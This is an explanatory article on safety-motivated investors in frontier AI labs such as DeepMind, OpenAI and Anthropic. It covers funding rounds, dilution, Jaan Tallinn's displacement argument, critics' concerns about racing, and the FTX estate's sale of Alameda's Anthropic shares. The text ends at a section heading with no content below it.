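# Safety-motivated investors in frontier AI labs and the FTX stake in Anthropic

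## How AI labs raise money and who their safety-motivated backers were

Safety-motivated capital is money that people give to or invest in an artificial intelligence (AI) lab mainly because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. It is a small part of the money that has gone into the field, but it arrived early. Backers of this kind helped fund DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 and which Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit in 2015; and Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Each became a frontier lab, an organisation that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The backers hoped to make the labs more careful. Their critics, several of whom share the same fears, think the money mainly produced more labs and a faster race between them.

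One of these stakes was also connected to a financial fraud. Alameda Research, a trading firm tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares. FTX and Alameda went bankrupt in November 2022, and the court-supervised managers who took them over (the FTX estate) sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion to repay creditors. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) and then fell closer to $1 trillion.

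### Gifts and shares

A lab can take outside money as a gift or as payment for shares, and a backer's later rights depend heavily on which it was. Someone who donates to a nonprofit owns none of it, has no claim on its income, usually has no vote, and has no stake to sell. In the United States, the donor can normally deduct the gift from taxable income and can attach written conditions before giving the money. The nonprofit's directors must then use it for the organisation's charitable purpose. A state attorney general ordinarily enforces that duty. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI raised the harder question of how far a donor can enforce it in court.

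A shareholder owns part of a company and has a claim on whatever remains after it has paid its debts, so the share price moves with the company's prospects. Most shares also carry votes on the election of directors and on some large decisions. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), for example, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new fund for public purposes, subject to stockholder approval. But shareholders do not run the business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside the shareholders' financial interests. That form gives directors legal room to put safety ahead of profit in a given decision, but it does not let investors who care about safety order them to do so.

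### Rounds, prices and dilution

A young company sells its shares in batches called rounds. A small "seed" round often comes first, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. One investor, the lead, usually negotiates the price and terms, and others join on the same or similar terms. When investors ask for more shares than the company is offering, the round is oversubscribed and the company can choose which investors to accept.

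AI labs raise large rounds early because they need enormous computing power long before they have much to sell. When Anthropic announced its $580 million Series B in 2022, it had a team of around 40 and planned to spend the money on large-scale experimental infrastructure.

A company and its investors state the price of a funding round as a valuation. The pre-money valuation is what they agree the company is worth before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation adds that cash. For example, if a company's founders hold all 8 million shares and an investor pays $2 million for 2 million new ones, each share is priced at $1. The pre-money valuation is $8 million, the post-money valuation is $10 million, and the investor owns 2 million of 10 million shares, or 20%.

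A year later the company sells 2.5 million new shares to other people at $4 each. The 10 million existing shares are now worth $40 million before the money, and the sale brings in $10 million, for a post-money valuation of $50 million. The first investor still has 2 million shares, but there are now 12.5 million in all, so the stake has fallen to 16%. This fall is dilution. In general:

new percentage = old percentage × (1 − new money ÷ post-money valuation)

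In the example, the stake falls to 20% × (1 − 10 ÷ 50) = 16%. Its value has grown from $2 million to $8 million, so an early backer can become much richer while owning a smaller share of the company. Five rounds that each sold a fifth of the company would cut the original 20% to about 6.6%. Some investors negotiate a right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage, which in the example would have cost another $2 million. Few individuals can afford this once rounds run to billions of dollars. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large round, has never disclosed how much he holds. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* notes that his proceeds would depend on dilution in later rounds and on whether he had already sold any shares.

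Shares can also change hands in a secondary sale, in which an existing holder sells to a new one. The company issues no shares and receives no money, so nobody's stake is diluted. The FTX estate's 2024 sale was a secondary sale. In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company offers shares to the general public for the first time, and they begin to trade on an exchange.

### Votes and seats

Founders and employees normally hold common shares, while outside investors buy preferred shares, whose advantages are mostly financial. If the invented company had sold itself for $5 million just after its first round, a plain 20% stake would have brought the investor $1 million. With a standard preference, the investor could have taken back the full $2 million it invested before the common shareholders received anything. Preferred shares usually convert into common shares at an IPO.

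Preferred shares often carry votes, but a company can sell non-voting shares, whose holders get the full financial gain but have no say in who sits on the board. Anthropic also has the reverse arrangement. According to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a report by Fortune, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company and holds a class of shares with no economic value. These shares let the trustees elect a growing part of the seven-member board, eventually a majority. An outsider can therefore infer little about a backer's control from the size of its investment.

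The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves major steps such as issuing new shares. A backer with a board seat has one vote among several and must use it in the interest of the company or, at a nonprofit, of its purpose. A board observer may attend meetings but has no vote, and companies commonly reserve the right to send observers out of the room. Tallinn was a director of DeepMind (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Jaan Tallinn*). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was only an observer at Anthropic, according to a New York Times article reproduced in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026).

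### How the fear of AI reached people with money

Between about 2008 and 2015, several people who had made fortunes in internet companies became convinced that AI might one day destroy humanity. The mathematician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human ability far behind. Later writers described how this might cause harm that nobody intended, because a sufficiently capable system may reach the goal its programmers gave it by means they never considered. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which comes to treat the atoms in human bodies as raw material.

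Tallinn met these ideas through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who published them online. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* gives the fullest account. In 2007 Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote a program to collect the rest of Yudkowsky's writings, more than 1,000 articles and posts, sort them by date and format them for his phone, and then spent most of a year reading them. He wrote to Yudkowsky, and the two met for four hours at a café in Millbrae, near San Francisco's airport. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* dates the meeting to March 2009. After the meeting, Tallinn gave $5,000 to Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

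Larger sums followed, including nearly $200,000 that Tallinn put up in 2012 to co-found the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Around the same time, neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images, which made very capable machines seem less remote. Some people who worked on the harms of AI thought it was too early to plan restraints for a technology nobody yet understood. Others, Popular Science reported, thought the focus on existential risk drew attention away from biased algorithms already in use.

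Scattered people worried about AI became a source of funds largely through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to seek the most good per unit of money or effort. It took shape around 2010, and its adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Donors, researchers and grantmakers met at the same events and recommended one another. Tallinn got to know Dario Amodei through MIRI. Amodei was a researcher who went on to work at Google and OpenAI and then to lead Anthropic. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted him immediately on hearing that he was leaving OpenAI to start a company.

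Holden Karnofsky's career and family ties show how closely connected the funders and labs were. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, with Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are the grantmaker's main funders. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, Fortune (2025) reported, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president. He now works at Anthropic on its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Most of Anthropic's early employees also came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, as Nolan found. These ties let new labs raise money quickly, on trust, but they also meant that the people best placed to judge a lab were often friends or relatives of those who ran it.

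### The backers and their motives

Investors who could make a lot of money from a stake in an AI lab have a strong incentive to describe the investment as a public service. Money they spent on AI safety with no chance of profit is better evidence of a safety motive, especially if they spent it before investing.

By that test, Jaan Tallinn's motive is the best documented. He had funded safety research for about a decade before Anthropic existed. By 2018 he had given MIRI more than $600,000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute more than $310,000. He said he wanted his investments to displace money from people who did not care about the danger. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* relays a CNBC report that he did not expect Anthropic to be profitable. That claim comes from unnamed people and surfaced when the stake was already extremely valuable, so it is weaker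 evidence of his motive than the earlier gifts. He also offered to support safety research at OpenAI, but in the end put no money into it.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have a similar record through Open Philanthropy, which has been among the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz told the New York Times on the day of the IPO. He said this five years after they invested, but their spokesman said the couple had moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. NDTV Profit reports that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, but the company's own announcement (Anthropic, 2021), which is the better source, lists him by name and does not mention the grantmaker.

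A much less famous backer is the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and now called Macroscopic Ventures. It bought shares in both of Anthropic's first two rounds. According to the EA Forum, it also committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation in May 2021, the month Anthropic announced its first round. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists its current aims as reducing existential risks from conflict and from catastrophic misuse of AI, and improving AI welfare. A safety motive is easy to believe here because a nonprofit has no owners to enrich.

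In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on technological risk and that Tallinn co-founded. He also helped start OpenAI that year. His concern about AI safety at the time is on record, but whether it remained his main motive is open to dispute, since he later founded xAI, a competing lab.

The evidence is mixed on whether safety concerns motivated Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, to back DeepMind. His foundation gave MIRI $1.6 million, so he took AI safety seriously enough to fund research on it. But the DeepMind shares belonged to Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests other people's money for profit, and the gift does not explain why the firm bought them.

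Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, is the backer whose safety motive is most doubtful. He was effective altruism's best-known example of "earning to give", or making money in order to donate it, and his foundation funded work on AI safety. Anthropic said that he led its Series B and that two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, but it gave no reason for his interest. Alameda bought stakes in many start-ups with no connection to AI safety, and in 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers. He may well have cared about the risk from AI, but his gifts are poor evidence of it because the money came from a business he ran fraudulently.

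These backers appear in five episodes:

| Episode | Date | Backer | Form of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 to 2014 | Founders Fund (Thiel), Tallinn, Musk | Purchase of shares |
| OpenAI | From 2015 | Musk, Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy | Donations to a nonprofit |
| Anthropic, Series A | 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Purchase of new shares |
| Anthropic, Series B | 2022 | Bankman-Fried (lead, through Alameda), Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Purchase of new shares |
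| FTX sale | 2024 | FTX estate, as seller | Secondary sale of Alameda's Anthropic shares |

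## The case for investing: displacing indifferent money and gaining a voice

The usual defence of safety-motivated investing is about who owns a lab rather than how much money the lab has. Jaan Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". On the podcast Manifold in 2024, he said he invested in AI companies despite his fear of AI because he wanted to "have a voice in a company and displace investors that do not care". His friends and colleagues gave The Wall Street Journal the same reasoning in September 2026. According to ERR News' summary of the report, *WSJ: Estonian tech guru 'terrified' of AI*, Tallinn thinks an investor less concerned about safety might have taken his place at Anthropic if he had stayed out.

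Displacement should make the investment harmless, or nearly so, because the lab ends up with the same amount of money either way. The voice should make it useful. Taken together, the argument has five premises:

1. The lab will start, and will grow at about the same pace, whether or not the safety-minded investor takes part.
2. The investor's money replaces money that someone else would have put in.
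3. Owning shares gives the investor access to the people who run the lab.
4. That access changes decisions that matter for safety.
5. The investor who lost the place would have used the same access worse.

If the premises about money are true but those about access are false, the investment does no harm, but it also does nothing for safety unless the investor gives the profits away. If only the premises about access are true, the investor has to weigh the influence gained against the harm of having sped up the lab.

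### Taking another investor's place

Suppose a lab raises $100 million, of which a safety-minded investor supplies $30 million. If other investors would gladly have supplied the whole $100 million, the lab is no richer for the investor's involvement, and indifferent people own fewer of its shares. If the others would have stopped at $70 million, the investor has displaced nobody and the lab has $30 million more to spend on computing power. Most real cases probably fall in between. If the others would have gone up to $90 million:

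additional money = total with the investor − total without the investor = $100 million − $90 million = $10 million

The remaining $20 million, two thirds of the investment, is displacement.

This arithmetic leaves out two effects. An extra bidder can push up the share price, which lets the lab raise more money for the same dilution. The displaced investors also still have their $20 million, which they may put into a rival lab. In that case, displacing them has improved one company's shareholder base without slowing the field.

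The claim that the lab would exist anyway depends on what its founders would have done if the first funding round had fallen through. Dario Amodei was already leaving OpenAI when Tallinn contacted him, which supports the claim, but leaving an employer is much easier than paying to train large models. Good evidence that without that round the founders would have stayed where they were, or settled for a small research group, would refute the claim for Anthropic.

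Tallinn seems to have checked whether other money was available. According to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*, he asked Amodei to look for offers from venture capital funds before he invested, because he wanted to take another investor's place without adding resources that would speed up AI. The account appeared after Anthropic's listing in November 2026, so it is weaker evidence than a document from 2021 would be. If it is accurate, he was trying to satisfy the displacement premise at the time, rather than inventing it afterwards to justify a fortune. Whether the premise was true depends on the offers Amodei received. Firm offers of similar size, at a similar price, would support it, and a lack of them would refute it.

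There may not have been many such offers. Venture capitalists "weren't sold on Anthropic" in 2021, according to QOSHE's *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026), which reposts a Forbes article. The company had no public product or revenue and wanted hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei recalled that investors did not see AI as a "supersexy, exciting thing". Her brother nevertheless raised $1.1 billion quickly. That total probably includes the $704 million from the rounds that Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried led. If so, it is weak evidence of how much indifferent money was available.

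Tallinn also tried to limit the harm by keeping his investments small. He told Manifold that his main constraint was to avoid accelerating the companies and that he was therefore never a major investor. His record at DeepMind fits that account. In a comment on the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. His Anthropic investment fits it less well. Ámbito reports that he paid $60 million across the first two rounds, which is under a tenth of what they raised in total. But he led the first round, worth $124 million, and a lead's commitment can bring a lab more than the lead's own money by persuading hesitant investors to join.

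### Votes, conversations and board seats

A vote is the only kind of influence a shareholder can enforce, but it gives small shareholders little power, and at Anthropic it now gives little to any outside shareholder. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports from the company's 2026 prospectus that the founders collectively control a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. Ámbito puts Tallinn's stake at 1.15% after the May 2026 private funding round. Even with the support of every other outside shareholder, he could not win an ordinary vote that the founders opposed.

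Tallinn has mostly relied on conversation instead. dv.ee's *Финансируемый Яаном Таллинном ИИ-стартап начал сотрудничество с американской биржевой компанией* (2025) reports that he describes the purpose of his investments as sitting in kitchens and talking to people. This kind of influence needs no majority and can reach founders while they are still making up their minds, but it depends entirely on persuasion. When Manifold's host, the physicist Steve Hsu, asked whether he visited Anthropic's headquarters to yell at Amodei to stop, Tallinn said he did not try because it would not work.

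The influence also seems to shrink as a lab grows. On Manifold in April 2026, Tallinn said that Anthropic's board had expanded, leaving each stakeholder with less and less of a voice. He lives in Estonia, and he added that events moved so fast that they were hard to follow from out of town.

It is also unclear how much of Jaan Tallinn's access came from owning shares. In 2011, a decade before Anthropic's first round, he contacted Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei about the dangers of AI. ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel* describes a call that year in which he told them he put his chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in double digits. Later he met regularly with Amodei and others at OpenAI, where he had invested nothing. A shareholder may still learn about a decision earlier than a friend does, or get an answer when founders are too busy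 for friends. The premise that investing gives access depends on such advantages, and it would fail if safety researchers with no stake got the same meetings and information.

Helping to choose a director can give a backer more lasting influence than votes or conversation. A director sees internal information and stays on the board when later rounds dilute the backer's stake. The best time to ask is the first large round, when the company is small and the lead investor is negotiating the terms. Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted someone he trusted on Anthropic's board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had moved to Open Philanthropy. In 2026 he told Manifold that he had not taken a seat himself partly because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would get in the way of his work with groups such as the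 Future of Life Institute.

The two explanations fit together. As a director, Tallinn would have owed the company a duty that clashed with the institute's campaign to limit what AI companies may do. Having a trusted colleague on the board instead left him free to campaign, but that colleague owed the company the same duty and did not have to take Tallinn's advice. Open Philanthropy had earlier tried a similar approach at OpenAI, making a grant that came with a board seat.

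### When a voice changes a decision

An investor can have plenty of access and still change nothing. Founders who already share the investor's fears would probably have made the careful choice anyway, and an investor cannot compel founders to make it when commercial pressure pushes them the other way. Tallinn told Manifold that he does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do. An investor's voice is therefore most likely to matter when founders are undecided, or when the investor brings an argument or a contact that they lack.

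In *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity*, a 2023 essay for Newsweek, Tallinn wrote that he took part in the discussions that led Google to promise an ethics board as a condition of buying DeepMind, but that the effort ultimately failed. He had kept investing to have "a voice of concern from the inside", he wrote, but sympathetic people within the labs could do only so much under their companies' constraints. The same year he told Semafor that "Plan A failed".

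To support the claim that investors can influence a lab's safety decisions, a backer would need to point to a specific decision that was safer after an investor intervened, and to some sign that the lab would otherwise have decided differently. Years of friendly meetings without one such decision would count heavily against the claim.

The comparison with the displaced investor is harder to test, because that investor never got the shares. An investor who cares only about returns might press a lab to release products early or sell itself to the highest bidder. But many investors leave such choices to the founders, so displacing one of them would not spare the lab any harmful pressure. The premise that the displaced investor would have been a worse influence would fail if the next in line was a passive fund, a buyer of non-voting shares or another person worried about AI.

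The case for investing is weaker when outside shareholders have little power, because it then matters less who they are. If Anthropic's founders can ignore Tallinn, they could probably have ignored an indifferent investor in his place. The case is strongest at a lab where outside shareholders have enough power to do real damage, but at such a lab a small, safety-motivated shareholder may be too weak to stop the others.

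### A safety-minded lab at the frontier

Another argument for investing is that if several companies are going to build very powerful AI, the world may be safer when at least one of the leaders takes catastrophic risk seriously. Helping that company exist and keep up would then be worthwhile no matter whose money the investment replaced, and even if the backer never spoke to the founders.

Anthropic presented itself in roughly these terms from the start. In May 2021 Amodei said the company wanted to make research advances that would produce "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them in a way that benefits people. He welcomed investors who supported that mission and said Anthropic expected to concentrate on research in the immediate term (MergerLinks, 2021).

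The company explained its reasoning more fully in a 2023 essay, "Core Views on AI Safety". It argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some methods for making models safer work only on large models. Researchers therefore need access to the most capable systems. Outsiders can study released models but cannot change how a lab trains its next one. Anthropic could test Constitutional AI, its method of constraining a model with a written set of rules, on models as it built them.

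The benefit of the research is hard to separate from the danger it is meant to reduce. Tallinn told Manifold that AI safety research had proved "a double-edged sword", because developers used almost every advance to make models more capable. Someone who understands a model better can also train it more cheaply. The case for doing this research at a frontier lab would fail if outsiders made the same discoveries, or if the capability gains regularly outweighed the safety gains.

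A careful lab might also change how its competitors behave. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns. In 2026 the company delayed the release of Mythos, an especially capable model. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to the view that AI companies would not regulate themselves, and he hoped it would relieve the pressure on everyone else to release quickly. But when Manifold's host asked whether he had helped bring about the delay, he said not directly. The episode therefore supports having a safety-minded lab at the frontier much more than it supports having a safety-minded shareholder.

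The example could spread through competition for staff. Tallinn said on the same programme that leaders who dismiss the risk from AI find it harder to hire talented people, and he suggested that this was partly why Mark Zuckerberg had to spend so heavily on recruitment at Meta. If he is right, a lab that takes the danger seriously makes hiring more expensive for labs that ignore it. The example will have spread if competitors adopt a careful lab's demanding practices as well as its easy ones.

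The last part of the argument is that governments may listen more closely to a company that builds the most capable models than to a critic who has never trained one. By 2023 Anthropic had supported the idea of government oversight of AI, Semafor reported. But it did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter that year calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. A university researcher could have signed with little risk. A frontier lab may get a better hearing from officials while losing some of its freedom to urge them to halt the industry.

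In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks without appropriate safeguards, according to NDTV Profit. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic otherwise tried to sound like a normal company. Lawyers shape such documents to warn buyers of shares, so neither the warning nor its brevity reveals much about what Anthropic's leaders believe.

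The plans he describes are more informative. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its competitors do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A lab in that position can propose a slowdown but will not slow down first to set the norm.

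Tallinn thinks no single lab can usefully stop on its own, because the others would carry on. He told Manifold that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, once hoped to build a comfortable lead, stop, and use the lead to make AI safer. Tallinn said this became unworkable after OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI entered the field, because people and ideas move between companies, which keeps any one of them from getting far ahead. The argument for a safety-minded lab may therefore have been strongest for DeepMind when it was well ahead, and each later lab that safety-minded people funded weakened it.

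### Where the two arguments conflict

An investor who relies on displacement hopes that the lab did not need the money. An investor who wants a safety-minded lab at the frontier hopes to have helped it get there. For any given dollar, these hopes exclude each other:

| What would have happened without the investor | Displacement | Helping a safety-minded lab |
|---|---|---|
| Others would have supplied all the money | Succeeds, with no direct speed-up | The investor deserves no credit for the lab's existence |
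| The lab would have raised less | Succeeds in part | The investor deserves some credit, and some responsibility for faster development |
| The lab would not have started | Fails | The investor deserves much of the credit, and much of the responsibility for adding a competitor |

Tallinn had mixed feelings when he invested in Anthropic. He told Semafor that "it's great to have this safety-focused thing", but that it was also "proliferation", since another lab could add to the competition and speed up development. If venture capitalists had been ready to fund the whole round, his money could not have caused either the benefit or the harm.

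A defender can reconcile the arguments by saying that the money didn't change the lab's size but gave it more careful owners. The case then depends again on whether shareholders influence anything. A defender could also say that the earliest money helped the lab to start and later money displaced other investors. This is plausible for a company that struggles to raise its first round and then becomes popular with investors. But the displacement would then happen in later rounds, when a small backer has little say over the terms or the board. Tallinn had the most leverage in the first round, when venture capitalists were least interested in taking his place.

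## The case against: more labs, faster progress and borrowed credibility

Many of the strongest critics of safety-motivated investing share Jaan Tallinn's fears about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays first persuaded Tallinn that AI was dangerous, thinks every frontier lab should shut down. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him as calling OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better. He added that "none of this makes a difference" and that the law should treat all the labs the same way.

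Tallinn's leverage over Anthropic was greatest in its first funding round, but critics think early investment also does the most damage. They argue that it turns a group of worried researchers into a company that has to compete. That competition leaves rivals less time for safety work, and the company's reputation for caution attracts staff and capital that an ordinary AI company could not get. By the time the early backers have doubts, they own too small a share to stop the company.

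### From research group to competitor

A lab that wants to study the most dangerous models has to build them, and each generation costs much more than the last. Donors and friends can pay for the first models, but the lab needs investors who expect a return to fund later ones. To earn that return, it has to sell products that customers prefer to a competitor's. The lab can end up helping to create the danger it set out to study, even if nobody involved has changed their mind about the risk.

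Critics think this happened at Anthropic. In 2022 Dario Amodei said the company should build models close to the state of the art, because the important safety problems appear in those models, but should not race ahead or build bigger models than other labs. In the spring of 2023 a leaked pitch to investors described a planned model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, which would require a billion dollars over 18 months. Amazon later invested $8 billion in the company.

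Critics say the first backers should have seen this coming from what the founders had done at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Researchers then considered a few dozen chips a large number, and some colleagues argued for growing the models more gradually. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release to give itself time to make the model safe. At least one Anthropic employee considers Hao an unreliable source on the company. In January 2020, Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic also published a paper on how language models improve with more data, computing power and size. Critics say it showed competitors where to invest.

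Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted Altman. Each time, safety-minded people backed an alternative they trusted more, but the lab they distrusted carried on, so there was one more lab in the race.

Musk now largely agrees. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, he told The Economist in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance. He cited Anthropic's split from OpenAI as evidence that he had sped up the race he had hoped to slow. "All roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said in the same interview, which MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* also covered. Musk owns a competing lab, so it suits him to describe the race as unstoppable, but he was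 also admitting that his plan had backfired.

Tallinn answers with the displacement argument, that Anthropic would have become a competitor even without him. He thinks the founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a higher valuation, and that they preferred investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to shape their early strategy.

Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*, proposes that people avoid the problem by not investing in any AI company that "could plausibly be funding constrained". This rule would let a worried investor buy Google shares on the stock market. Whether it would have ruled out investing in Anthropic in 2021 depends on what other offers the founders could have had.

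### Less time for safety

A lab that delays a release to test a model risks losing customers, staff and publicity to a rival that releases first. The more rivals it has, the greater that risk. Suppose a lab wants to spend twelve more weeks testing a finished model and thinks that each rival has a 2% chance, in any given week, of releasing something as good. Then:

chance that a rival releases first = 1 − 0.98^(12 × number of rivals)

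The chance is about 22% with one rival, 38% with two and 62% with four. The lab cares as much about safety as before, but each week of testing carries more risk when there are more rivals. These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that rivals act independently. In practice, one lab's release makes the others hurry, which strengthens the effect, while an agreement to wait would weaken it.

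The calculation depends on what each lab expects its rivals to do. A new lab can therefore lead other labs to spend less time on testing even if it intends to be patient, because its competitors cannot be sure of that.

Tallinn saw this problem when he invested, and called the new company "proliferation". In 2023 he told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but that he was not sure it should be doing such dangerous work. "I'm not sure if anyone should be," he said. He thought the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power that labs may use to train new models. A strict enough cap would have stopped Anthropic from building the models it was raising money for.

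Defenders think critics exaggerate how much one more company speeds up AI progress. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, a commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* argued that slightly better scores on a few selected tests, a year after OpenAI's GPT-4, were "hardly a major accelerant". Another replied that perception may matter more than the scores, since rivals respond to the claim that they have fallen behind. Both could be right about a single release, but the larger question is the combined effect of many such releases.

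Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has defended some early acceleration on the grounds that it makes later progress more gradual. Chips keep improving whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If labs hold back for years, unused computing power builds up, which researchers call a hardware overhang. Whoever finally uses it could produce a sudden jump in AI ability that society has no time to prepare for.

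Critics reply that labs' demand for chips also increases the supply. Microsoft built more data centres to serve OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production. If the extra demand creates more computing power than the labs use up, racing early makes the overhang worse.

Defenders also argue that if everyone who fears AI refuses to build it, progress may slow a little, but only people who dismiss the danger will be building the most advanced systems. They doubt that a few months of delay would justify that. Critics think defenders overlook how much safety-minded people have sped up progress, both through their own research and by making the work respectable.

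### What a safety reputation can buy

Relatively few people can train a frontier model, and some of the best worry about what it might do. An engineer who would never work for an openly reckless company might join one funded by people they respect. Good engineers produce better models, which attract more investors. A small investment from someone known for worrying about AI safety could therefore help a lab much more than the money alone would.

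Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round because he did not want to signal that another lab was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. The company had invited several people from effective altruism and from the online community around Yudkowsky's writings. Dai suspected it wanted their implied endorsement.

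Tallinn took the same concern seriously, and around the time he invested he discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also worked at MIRI. He has since accepted that having investors known to care about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. But it is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused to invest.

The evidence for a wider effect is suggestive but thin. One commenter on *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* had the impression that many newcomers to AI safety felt positively about Anthropic by default because of its links to effective altruism. Anthropic has also recruited from the organisations that might otherwise have judged it from outside. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. One critic's rough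 count puts more than half of effective altruism's AI safety talent at the company, though others doubt that figure. This doesn't show that the early investors caused the recruitment, since Anthropic also offers high pay and access to frontier models.

A good reputation may also weaken demand for regulation, because officials who believe responsible people are in charge may see less need for binding rules. One critic considers Anthropic somewhat less harmful per dollar than an average AI company, but thinks it could still turn out to be the worst of them because its partial attention to safety might create false confidence and block good laws.

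Defenders answer that safety-minded staff can restrain a company from within. They do research that outsiders cannot, and they can resign, which hurts a lab more than a complaint from a small shareholder. One employee who joined in 2021 has a written list of events that would make them leave. It includes a severe or wilful breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee has also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay.

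Such personal commitments are useful only if it is clear what triggers them. When Anthropic adopted a third version of the scaling policy, a critic asked why the change did not count as a breach in spirit. A company that changes its rules by the proper procedure may never formally break them.

### Why the first backers cannot undo it

An investor who regrets the investment cannot take the money back from the company. Selling the shares only passes them to another holder, who may care less about safety. The lab carries on at the same speed, and any benefit from displacement is lost.

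Voting gives investors little more control, and some early backers would not have had votes at all. Anthropic offered Dai a stake through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools several investors' money and appears as a single shareholder. The vehicle's manager, who was not known to be worried about AI, would have held the votes. Anthropic explained that start-ups commonly do this. Dai accepted the explanation but noted that such vehicles can also pass votes through to their investors.

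Later investors and suppliers have more leverage than early backers because the lab still needs them. A company that must raise billions every year and rents its computing power from a large technology company has good reason to keep its investors and that supplier happy. Some critics conclude that a lab must put profit first to stay at the frontier, whatever its founders want, and that it will then lobby against rules that threaten its income. A backer can still criticise the company publicly, but the company may leave that backer out of later funding rounds, and the criticism could lower the value of the backer's shares.

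Anthropic's voting structure complicates this argument. The founders can outvote much larger shareholders as well as Tallinn, so commercial investors cannot simply order the company to cut corners. How much protection this offers depends on the founders' judgement. It does little to reassure critics who think Amodei chose to race at OpenAI without any pressure from Anthropic's shareholders.

### What critics would fund instead

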